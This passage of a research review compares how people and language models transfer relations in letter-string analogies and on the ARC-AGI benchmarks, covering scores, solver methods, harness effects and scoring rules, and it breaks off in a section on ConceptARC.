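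Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often matched the source sentence by sentence, which offered a possible shortcut. When they reworded the right story to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. There were too few stories to tell whether the model's accuracy had really fallen more than people's. GPT-4's overall accuracy was also no worse than people's in either version, so its sensitivity to order is clearer evidence that it judged the stories differently.

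### Analogy or counting?

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled alphabets tested something besides analogy. A problem that Lewis and Mitchell discuss shows what they meant. The alphabet is

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

and the question is what pdic becomes if bfzt becomes bfzn. One way to solve it is as follows:

1. Compare bfzt with bfzn. Only the last letter has changed, from t to n.
2. Find t and n in the printed alphabet. The letter n comes straight after t.
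3. State the change as a relation, "replace the last letter with the next one".
4. Match the strings by position, which picks out c as the letter to change in pdic.
5. Find c in the printed alphabet and take the letter after it, which is s.

The answer is pdis. Someone who goes back to the ordinary alphabet at the fifth step will answer pdid, and someone who copies the new letter without forming a relation will answer pdin.

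In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) blamed the second and fifth steps, arguing that a solver has to turn letters into positions. Here t is 9th and n is 10th, a difference of one, and c is 24th, so the solver needs the 25th letter. Language models of the time were known to be bad at counting items in a list. If counting was the only obstacle, a model that could count reliably should solve the problems.

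They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 that could write and run computer programs. Nobody told it to use a program or that positions mattered. On its own initiative it typically wrote code to look up each letter's position, compared the positions, and found the letter that completed the target. The researchers marked 120 of its answers by hand. Their counts of errors imply these scores, each out of ten:

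| Change | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

The model solved 58% of the problems overall, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of 196 people recruited online. The first row, where it solved one of ten problems, supports the counting explanation. Of these ten, GPT-4 used code to measure the interval in the source only in the problem it solved. In the other nine, it wrongly assumed that the interval was one.

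Webb, Holyoak and Lu added several controls in the version they published in 2025 under the same title. GPT-4 without code execution solved 21.7% of the problems. GPT-4 with code execution solved 22.5% when told not to use it, so the improvement came from running code, not from some other difference between the two systems. Asking GPT-4 to reason in writing before it answered helped, but less than code did. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

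Hodel and West had posted their problems online before the training cutoff of this GPT-4 model, so the model might have seen them. To test this, Webb and colleagues wrote new problems with a second shuffled alphabet, and the version with code did almost as well on them.

### Do the problems require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise of this reply. They argue that solving the example requires only seeing which letter comes next, which their checks had shown GPT-4 could do, and not knowing that t is 9th or c is 24th. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string problems to involve no arithmetic. In their view, the models lack a general idea of "next" and "previous" that they can apply to any ordering they are given.

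Their argument is strongest for an interval of one, because an interval of two requires the solver to count to two or take the next letter twice. The designers' intentions also don't determine how a model has to solve a problem. A person can glance from t to n on the page, but a language model may have no equivalent.

The evidence on whether GPT-4 could read the alphabets seems contradictory. GPT-4 named neighbouring letters almost perfectly in one study but got the distance between letters wrong about nine times in ten in the other. The studies used different versions of GPT-4, and Lewis and Mitchell never moved more than 20 of the 26 letters. The questions also differed, and a model may be able to identify n as the letter after t without being able to work out how many places apart two letters are.

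Suppose, as a rough model, that GPT-4 needs two independent look-ups to solve a problem, each with a probability *r* of success, and makes no other mistakes. It will then solve the problem with probability *r*². If *r* is 97%, as in Lewis and Mitchell's checks, it should solve 94% of the problems. Webb and colleagues observed 21.7%, which would require an *r* of about 47%. So if failed look-ups are the whole explanation, look-ups must be far less reliable within an analogy than when the model does one at a time.

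GPT-4 may have had both the idea of "next" and the ability to find a neighbour, yet been unable to use them together in the format of the analogies. In the checks, it had a single question to answer. In the analogies, it was told to give only the answer, so it had to compare the strings, do both look-ups and combine the results without writing anything down. This would explain why written reasoning helped. Code both counts exactly and records intermediate results, so its success does not show which of these the model had been missing.

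The two sides also disagree about whether solving the problems with code counts as transfer. The program turns bfzt → bfzn into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, a much more familiar kind of problem. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve strange problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that this is a large part of what analogy is for. The system received only the strange version and found the restatement itself. That is a good reason to credit it with transfer on the successor problems, where it got 19 out of 20 right. To do this, it had to work out the relation from the source and apply it to the right letter of the target.

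Lewis and Mitchell point out that numbers helped much less with fixing and sorting. The system failed all 20 fixing problems, but Webb and colleagues found that 16 of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the source. In their example of a sorting problem, xklyw becomes xylkw. The intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, but "swap the second and fourth letters" describes the change equally well and gives a different answer for the target. About 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined were of this kind, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's when those models worked without code.

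### Children, adults and four models

Adults who are good at applying a letter-string rule to an unfamiliar alphabet have years of practice at puzzles and tests. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this transfer requires adult skill by comparing 42 children aged seven to nine with 62 adults and four models: Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers ran each model about 55 times on slightly different versions of the problems.

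Everyone solved five problems in the ordinary Latin alphabet, then the same five in the Greek alphabet (near transfer) and in an invented list of symbols (far transfer). The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were a secret code. The first problem in each set asked for the next letter or symbol:

```
Latin      a b  →  a c        g h  →  ?     (g i)
Symbols    * @  →  * %        ~ $  →  ?     (~ {)
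```

The symbol list began with `* @ % !` and later included the sequence `~ $ {`. Solvers could see the list when they answered. The other problems involved moving two places, moving back one place, or repeating letters as well as changing them.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Latin minus symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | −1 point |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | −5 points |
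| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | 37 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | 52 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | 22 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | 46 points |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children in the Latin alphabet but 19 points lower with the symbols. The children were far from expert, but their skill did not depend on the alphabet. An ordinary test in the Latin alphabet would have ranked GPT-4o well above them without revealing its weakness with the symbols.

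In the Greek condition, children and adults saw the Greek characters, which were unfamiliar to the children, while the models received the letters' names ("alpha", "beta" and so on) after showing that they could list them in order. The models therefore had an advantage in this near-transfer test, but they still did worse than in the Latin alphabet.

To find the step that was going wrong, the researchers then asked the models for the letter one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, even though its analogy accuracy fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, yet its analogy accuracy fell by 22 points between the two. Trouble reading the order of the alphabet cannot easily explain these drops. It could explain Llama's drop, because Llama also did badly at naming neighbouring symbols.

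In another check, each problem used only one rule. All four models could repeat a character in every alphabet tested, but they had trouble with the symbols when the rule was to go back or to move forward two places. Repeating a character requires no knowledge of the order, so these results, like those from the digit matrices, suggest that the models struggle to use a new order, not to handle strange characters.

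Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models could not build a working representation of an unfamiliar alphabet from a list they were given. A smaller follow-up supports this. The researchers reordered the symbols by the numbers computers use to store them, an order the models might have learned in training. Claude's accuracy with symbols rose from 40% to 72%, the same as its Greek score in that test and not clearly below its 84% in Latin. Gemma's rose from 4% to 36%. GPT-4o did not improve and Llama improved only slightly, so the unfamiliar order cannot fully explain the difficulty all four models had with symbols.

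They also sorted the wrong answers into types. Suppose ab becomes acc, and the solver has to change gh in the same way. The expected answer is gii, because the rule replaces the second letter with two copies of the letter that follows it in the alphabet.

| Type of answer | Example | Adults | Children | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | gii | 89% | 66% | 58% | 65% | 60% | 38% |
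| Copies the new letters literally | gcc | 0% | 0% | 5% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| Applies only part of the rule | gi or ghh | 2% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Applies a different rule from the set | | 0% | 1% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Copies one of the given strings | gh | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Anything else | | 9% | 23% | 9% | 12% | 20% | 22% |

(Another 5% of the children's answers were blank.)

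The literal answers are defensible, but no adult or child gave one here. Lewis and Mitchell found that people sometimes give them on longer strings, so a literal answer does not by itself show that the solver is a machine. The children's wrong answers tended to be further from the expected string than the models' wrong answers. Models often got some of the letters right, while a child might write something unrelated to the rule. A nearly correct answer is therefore not evidence that the solver transfers well.

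The set-up may have lowered the models' scores. The researchers limited answers to ten tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which left no room for written reasoning. They also let each model see its earlier answers so that it could learn as it went along. This usually helped, but in a small comparison Llama scored 43% on the symbols without its earlier answers and 20% with them. The earlier problems may therefore have confused Llama and caused part of its 52-point drop.

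### From words to letter patterns

With all these alphabets, the relation stays within a sequence of characters. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, asked people and models to carry a relation from the meanings of words to patterns of letters. In one problem, *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c and *circle* with C C, and the solver has to work out what goes with *oval*. The answer is c c, because a rectangle is a stretched square, an oval is a stretched circle, and stretching corresponds to changing capitals to lowercase.

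The researchers tested seven models and 194 students at Brown University, most of them undergraduates. Small or early models did poorly, but GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did not do significantly worse than people on the basic problems. Since the puzzles were new, this result counts against the view that such models can only reproduce familiar analogies.

A solver could also get the right answer from the letters alone, by noticing that capitals become lowercase. Musker and colleagues checked for this shortcut with problems in which several answers fit the letters but only one also fit the words. People and Claude 3 still gave the expected answer about 70% of the time, compared with about 35% for GPT-4 and Llama, although the three models had performed similarly on the basic problems.

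Other variations lowered all three models' scores more than people's. Changing the order of the example lines barely affected people but lowered the models' scores. Replacing the words with unrelated ones, such as *banana* and *fireplace*, lowered people's scores by only about 15 points, because they mostly learned to ignore the words and continue the letter pattern. GPT-4's score fell by about 60 points and Claude 3's by about 50, even though both could continue the same patterns well without the words.

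A second set of problems used facts about what the words refer to. For instance, the number of symbols matched an animal's number of legs, and the type of symbol showed whether it was a mammal. If a horse is `* * * *` and a chicken is `! !`, a human is `* *`. Claude 3 did about as well as people on every version. GPT-4 did at least as well as people when the problem involved only categories, such as male and female, but its accuracy fell to 20–30% when it had to produce a particular number of symbols. It also miscounted in a simpler check without analogies.

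Musker and colleagues take this as support for Webb and colleagues' point that poor counting can hide an ability to reason by analogy. But poor counting does not explain why reordering the examples or adding a few irrelevant words lowers the models' scores, or why GPT-4 has trouble with the digit matrices when the blank is moved.

### How to interpret a failure

The models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work because they wanted to test the original claim, which was about immediate answers to simple prompts. Stevenson and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2026, but its models are from 2024. The scores are therefore poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which can usually reason in writing and run code, the two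 aids that improved GPT-4's results.

The experiments establish that several models lost accuracy when the alphabet changed, while people lost little or none under the same conditions. The models' high scores in the ordinary alphabet had depended partly on its familiarity. Webb and colleagues do not dispute this in their reply. They address what the models lacked, which cannot be determined from a low score with a shuffled alphabet.

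GPT-4 could name the next letter when that was the only question, but this does not show that it could do so in the middle of an analogy. A fairer test would keep the analogy and make finding the next letter easier. For example, the tester could print "after t comes n" and "after c comes s" beside the problem and still require an immediate answer. If accuracy recovered, the look-ups had caused the errors. If the model still answered pdid or pdin, poor counting would be a much less plausible explanation.

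Giving a model a tool is a similar test, and it can show that the model already had an ability. GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 successor problems with code, so its earlier failures on such problems are no longer good evidence that it couldn't work out the relation, though they are still good evidence that it couldn't reliably use the relation without help. Which of these matters depends on whether the tester wants to know what the model can do alone or with the tools people normally give it.

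## What have the ARC benchmarks shown?

The letter-string studies tested a handful of models once each, whereas the ARC series is a similar experiment run three times. Each set contained problems that untrained people could solve and AI systems at first couldn't, and the next set followed once systems had caught up. Systems took about five years to reach high scores on the first set, at most fifteen months on the second and just over five months on the third.

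### ARC-AGI-1

The first version, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from about three examples. A public contest in 2020 drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one turned every example input into the right output. Such a search soon becomes unmanageable as the number of steps grows. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 combinations with two steps, a million with three and 10 billion with five.

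Language models did even worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). Progress then sped up. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, helped by systems that trained on each puzzle's own examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%, which roughly halved its errors.

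OpenAI trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, as the rules allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training contributed to o3's score.

Since June 2026, ten entries in the foundation's results table have had the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%, so the test can no longer separate the leading models. The ten may all be failing the same one or two puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles are faulty or ambiguous.

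### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids, but a solver may now have to apply several rules in sequence or work out from the examples what a symbol stands for. People needed about 300 seconds for each puzzle, compared with 30 for the earlier ones. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that each puzzle was solved by at least two of them within the permitted attempts. People can therefore solve each puzzle, though a typical person might not solve them all.

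ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of commercial and open models on all three benchmarks. These are some of the entries from 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 98.5% | 89.2% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling | 15 July | 79.5% | 36.5% | not listed |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
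| Beam 1.0 | 16 October | 74.0% | 23.5% | not listed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

The weaker models lose half or more of their score between the first benchmark and the second, while GPT-6.2 Astra loses less than three points. The second benchmark is also harder for people, so the drop is not a transfer gap. But it shows that models with good scores on the first benchmark can differ widely in how well they handle longer rules.

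The foundation's annual contest uses the same puzzles under stricter conditions. Teams submit a complete system, which runs without internet access on four modest graphics processors for at most 12 hours and gets two attempts at each test grid. In December 2025 the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won that year's contest with 91.25%. This is equivalent to 109.5 of the 120 puzzles, since a puzzle with two test grids can earn half credit. Four teams passed 85%.

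The organisers keep the private puzzles only on their own machines, so a leak is unlikely, but teams could still train on similar puzzles before submitting their systems.

### How the solvers work

The puzzle shown earlier, in which a red cell moves towards a blue one until they touch, can illustrate the main methods. The two cells share a row in the three examples but a column in the test.

One method, test-time training, adjusts the model itself to fit the puzzle:

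1. The system makes many variants of the examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours.
2. It hides the output of one example and trains the model to predict it from the others.
3. It repeats this with different variants and different hidden outputs.
4. It gives the adjusted model the test grid, records the answer, and discards the adjustments before the next puzzle.

Here the rotations would help a great deal, because rotating a row by 90 degrees turns it into a column. The model would practise moving the red cell vertically, although none of the original examples shows this. But the developers decided that a rule should still hold after rotation, so part of the generalisation comes from them, not the model.

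*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested whether the content of the examples matters or any extra training in the same format is enough. Training on a puzzle's correct examples raised accuracy on its test grid. With wrong outputs in the examples, the gain vanished and accuracy was 2%. The model was therefore learning something about the rule, although wrong examples can also mislead a model that would otherwise have guessed well.

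CompressARC has no training before it attempts a puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. ARC Prize gives its scores as roughly 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Evidently, some of the rules in ARC-AGI-1 can be recovered from three examples with almost no prior experience, but very few of those in ARC-AGI-2 can.

In the other main method, a language model writes a program for the puzzle, and the system checks it by running it on the examples. Suppose the first program puts the red cell in third place, which is right for two examples and wrong for the third. The system shows the model this error, and the model writes a new program that slides the red cell along its row until it is next to the blue one. This program gets all three examples right but will fail on the test. The intended rule fits the same examples, so checking against them cannot reveal the mistake. Solvers therefore often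 collect several programs that pass and compare their answers. With two attempts per grid, a solver that has also found the rule "move towards blue in any direction" can submit both answers and still get full marks.

ARC Prize chose the refinement loop, a cycle of proposing, checking and revising, as the theme of 2025. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq used one to guide GPT-5.2, running each candidate program, fixing its errors and combining the results of independent runs. Candidates can also be written in English. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a solver by Jeremy Berman that first evolved Python functions and later English instructions, which the model had to follow itself. With Grok-4, the English version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

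The best solvers of 2026 combine many such techniques. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, which ranks entries by their scores on the semi-private puzzles. Several copies of an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A refiner stage then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids.

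Much of Frieder's work went into fitting this on the contest's hardware. The model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Frieder removed some of its specialised parts, stored others with only three bits per number, and retrained the smaller model to behave like the original. A small second model, trained on records of the agents' work, predicts the next few words so that the main one runs faster. Frieder also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train the parameters for one of the two submissions selected for the final ranking.

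Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, which makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of abstraction. Faster software lets the agents try more programs, and trying a few more may be enough to find the right one.

### Is this transfer or search?

Search alone can solve some ARC puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It looks for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces a puzzle's examples, using built-in knowledge of things like shapes to decide what to try. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. Anyone who credits a system with abstraction for scoring 10% or 15% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore has to explain why AlexNot should not get the same credit.

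Blind search can't explain the high scores, because the systems behind them can't have tried enough programs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, can write about 62,000 tokens for each test grid in the contest's 12 hours. At 500 tokens per program, that is enough for about 120 programs, with none left for reasoning. A blind search through five-step programs would need billions. The limit isn't strict, because an agent can also write a program that itself tries many combinations. A solver that succeeds within this limit must start with good guesses, which come from what the model learned before it saw the puzzle.

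A system that scores well on ARC may have learned general ideas such as "towards" and "touching", or it may have learned a stock of rules from millions of practice puzzles. The second possibility is the knowledge overfitting that the organisers suspect. Both produce good first guesses, so a high score is consistent with either.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether solving some puzzles helps an agent solve others. It gave a stream of puzzles to agents built on the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and compared an agent that kept its stored experience with the same agent after a reset. When the agent had already met the tasks, stored experience cut the cost by 37% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 13% on ARC-AGI-3 games. It saved nothing on new puzzles and games. The agent therefore seems to have stored solutions rather than methods. However, this was an initial trial with few repetitions, and there may have been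 little to carry over because ARC's makers deliberately give each puzzle its own rule.

In this report's terms, a solver that finds the rule and applies it to the test grid transfers a relation, but usually only to a grid much like the example grids. Search is one way to find the relation. It becomes a rival explanation for the solver's success only when the solver makes so many guesses that it would do as well with a wrong idea of the puzzle as with a right one.

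### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

The foundation tried to limit such guessing in ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. It replaces puzzles with small games in which every guess uses up a move. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though some games allow only some of these actions. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. In one game, tu93, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, but first has to discover that it is a maze and which shapes are guards.

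Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones in new layouts, so a player who has understood the rules can reuse them. This reuse is a modest form of analogical transfer.

StochasticGoose won a 2025 preview contest on an early version of the benchmark. The program learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, largely by exploring until it happened on a solution. The approach did badly once the foundation began to penalise wasted moves.

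The final score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. For one level, let *h* be the baseline and *a* the system's number of actions. Then

level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]².

If a person needs 10 actions and the system 100, the score is (10/100)² = 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the person gives 25%. Reasoning and calculation between moves are free, and a level that the system doesn't finish scores zero. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but the formula as printed allows 1.15², or 132%.)

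The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Here is how an imaginary system might do in a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
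| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 4.75/15, or 32%, although the system finished four of the five levels. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so a system can't make up for failed levels by being very quick on the others.

The squaring makes scores easy to misread. A score of 63% might mean that a system failed about a third of the games, or that it finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each one, since (1/1.26)² is about 63%.

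The foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. It dropped games that fewer people finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't count. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

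### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, the highest score among the four leading models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

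Small open systems improved about as fast in the contest, which allowed them one graphics processor and nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 1.21% for the winner of the first milestone prize, The Duck by Tufa Labs. The Duck used a small open model that wrote and ran Python code while it played. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs had found that its hand-built tools made The Duck worse. In December, Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%.

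Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard for this contest. Each agent guesses how the game works, tests the guess with a short run of actions, and writes the result to a file. The files contain confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code, and remain available after older parts of the conversation have dropped out of the model's context. The agents learn about a game only through these files and the conversation, and Frieder did not train the weights on the test games.

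*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes another entry that started from the same open model and scored 16.53%. The two systems differ in too many ways, including their weights, for the comparison to show what caused the difference in scores. But it does show that the name of the base model is a poor predictor of an entry's score.

### Why did the harness matter so much?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Recordings of play show the model thinking at length before each action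 but making little progress, because it was working out the game again at every turn.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI added the settings one after the other and found that each helped, but it published a score only for the two combined.

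ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra give clearer evidence because they cover every level of reasoning effort. The scores below, from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for the 55 semi-private games. The provider adapter is a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
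| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the model scored 17.5% or 98.0% with the same weights, depending on what it could carry forward. A tester who had seen only the 17.5% score might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't infer the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it a great deal with the standard harness, perhaps because a model that has to rebuild its understanding every turn needs more thought. The last row is odd, since turning reasoning off gives twice the score of a little reasoning. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

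Nor did remembering cost more. At maximum effort the run with the standard harness cost $26,098 and the run with the adapter $17,332, or about $475 and $315 per game. (The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.)

By December the gap had narrowed for some models but not others. Faisal reports most of these figures, but the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's results table. The table lists a figure well above the model's standard score but doesn't name the harness.

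| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under one harness but trails it by two points under the other. With the adapter, all three models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them.

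### Which harness is fair?

The foundation favours a neutral harness partly because, if every model gets the same instructions and memory, differences in score come from the models. It also holds that a general intelligence should manage without special help, as people do when they solve the games at the testing centre with no preparation or tools. Each model is informed that the standard harness carries its whole reply into the next turn, so it can keep notes there.

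This argument is strong against a harness designed for the games. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the skill in the TR87 variant had come from the researchers, and it did not transfer to BP35.

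Another harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it has seen, and plan with it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the same games with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. But the games were public, and when a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher setting and kept the better result. The score shows what people and the model can achieve together, but it is poor evidence that the model could do as well on games nobody on the team had seen.

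OpenAI's two settings differ in that they contain no advice about games. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that its customers use them with that reasoning available. Removing it tests the model in a condition that training didn't prepare it for, whereas people remember their plans from one key press to the next.

Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" are fair if all customers can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores and points out that they measure different things. The standard score measures how well a model plays when it must choose what to write down, and the adapter score measures how well it plays with the memory its makers designed. The adapter score is the better guide to abstraction,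 since a model can infer a rule correctly and then fail to retain it.

### What goes wrong, and what goes right

Poor memory does not explain every failure. Opus 4.6 made no progress in BP35 even with a harness that managed its history. *Guessing Without Momentum: A Language Model States the Rules but Skips the Test* (2026) names in its subtitle a fault that more memory would not fix. A model that never checks its guess can carry a wrong rule from level to level.

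Researchers disagree about how much trouble the models have seeing the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, limits performance. The foundation's TR87 result suggests otherwise, since Opus 4.6 received the same kind of grid and almost completed the game once it had the right strategy. Both views may be right about different systems, because a small open model may be unable to pick out objects from 4,096 numbers when a leading commercial model can.

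The recordings show that GPT-6 Astra has overcome most of these problems. It invented a compact notation for its notes. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

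In a separate trial, the foundation let Astra write and run code. For the maze game tu93, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. Much of its play was therefore search, but it searched within a model of the game that it had built from a few observations. The action score measures how much experience a system needs, which was Chollet's original concern, but not how much computing the system does with that experience.

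### After a full score

A score of 99.9% or 100% on hidden games, with less trial and error than people need, is strong evidence that these models can work out unfamiliar rules and apply them in new layouts. Shortcuts are a much less likely explanation here than for a high score on the grid puzzles, because the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones and a random player almost never completes a level. The models may still have practised on imitations of the public games, which developers had for five months before Astra's result.

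The foundation does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. The games have a narrow format that few tasks outside games share. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal.

The foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will target what the organisers call the invention gap. Its tasks are meant to require new ideas, whereas the earlier benchmarks required the solver to discover a rule that someone else had written.

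## Do correct answers come from the intended abstraction?

A solver can fill in an ARC grid correctly while following a rule the puzzle's author didn't intend. Some researchers have looked for such cases by asking the model to state its rule and comparing it with the intended one, while others have examined the model's internal workings.

Both methods rest on psychology's distinction between performance, which is how someone does on a test, and competence, which is the general ability the test is meant to measure. Someone can score above their competence by using a shortcut, or below it because of an accidental slip.

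### ConceptARC

Most ARC puzzles stand alone, so a right answer to a puzzle about counting doesn't show that the solver can count in other puzzles. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore groups puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids for each puzzle, 480 grids in all. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that share a shape, and in another, only the lines that share a direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they match but only the left half if they differ.

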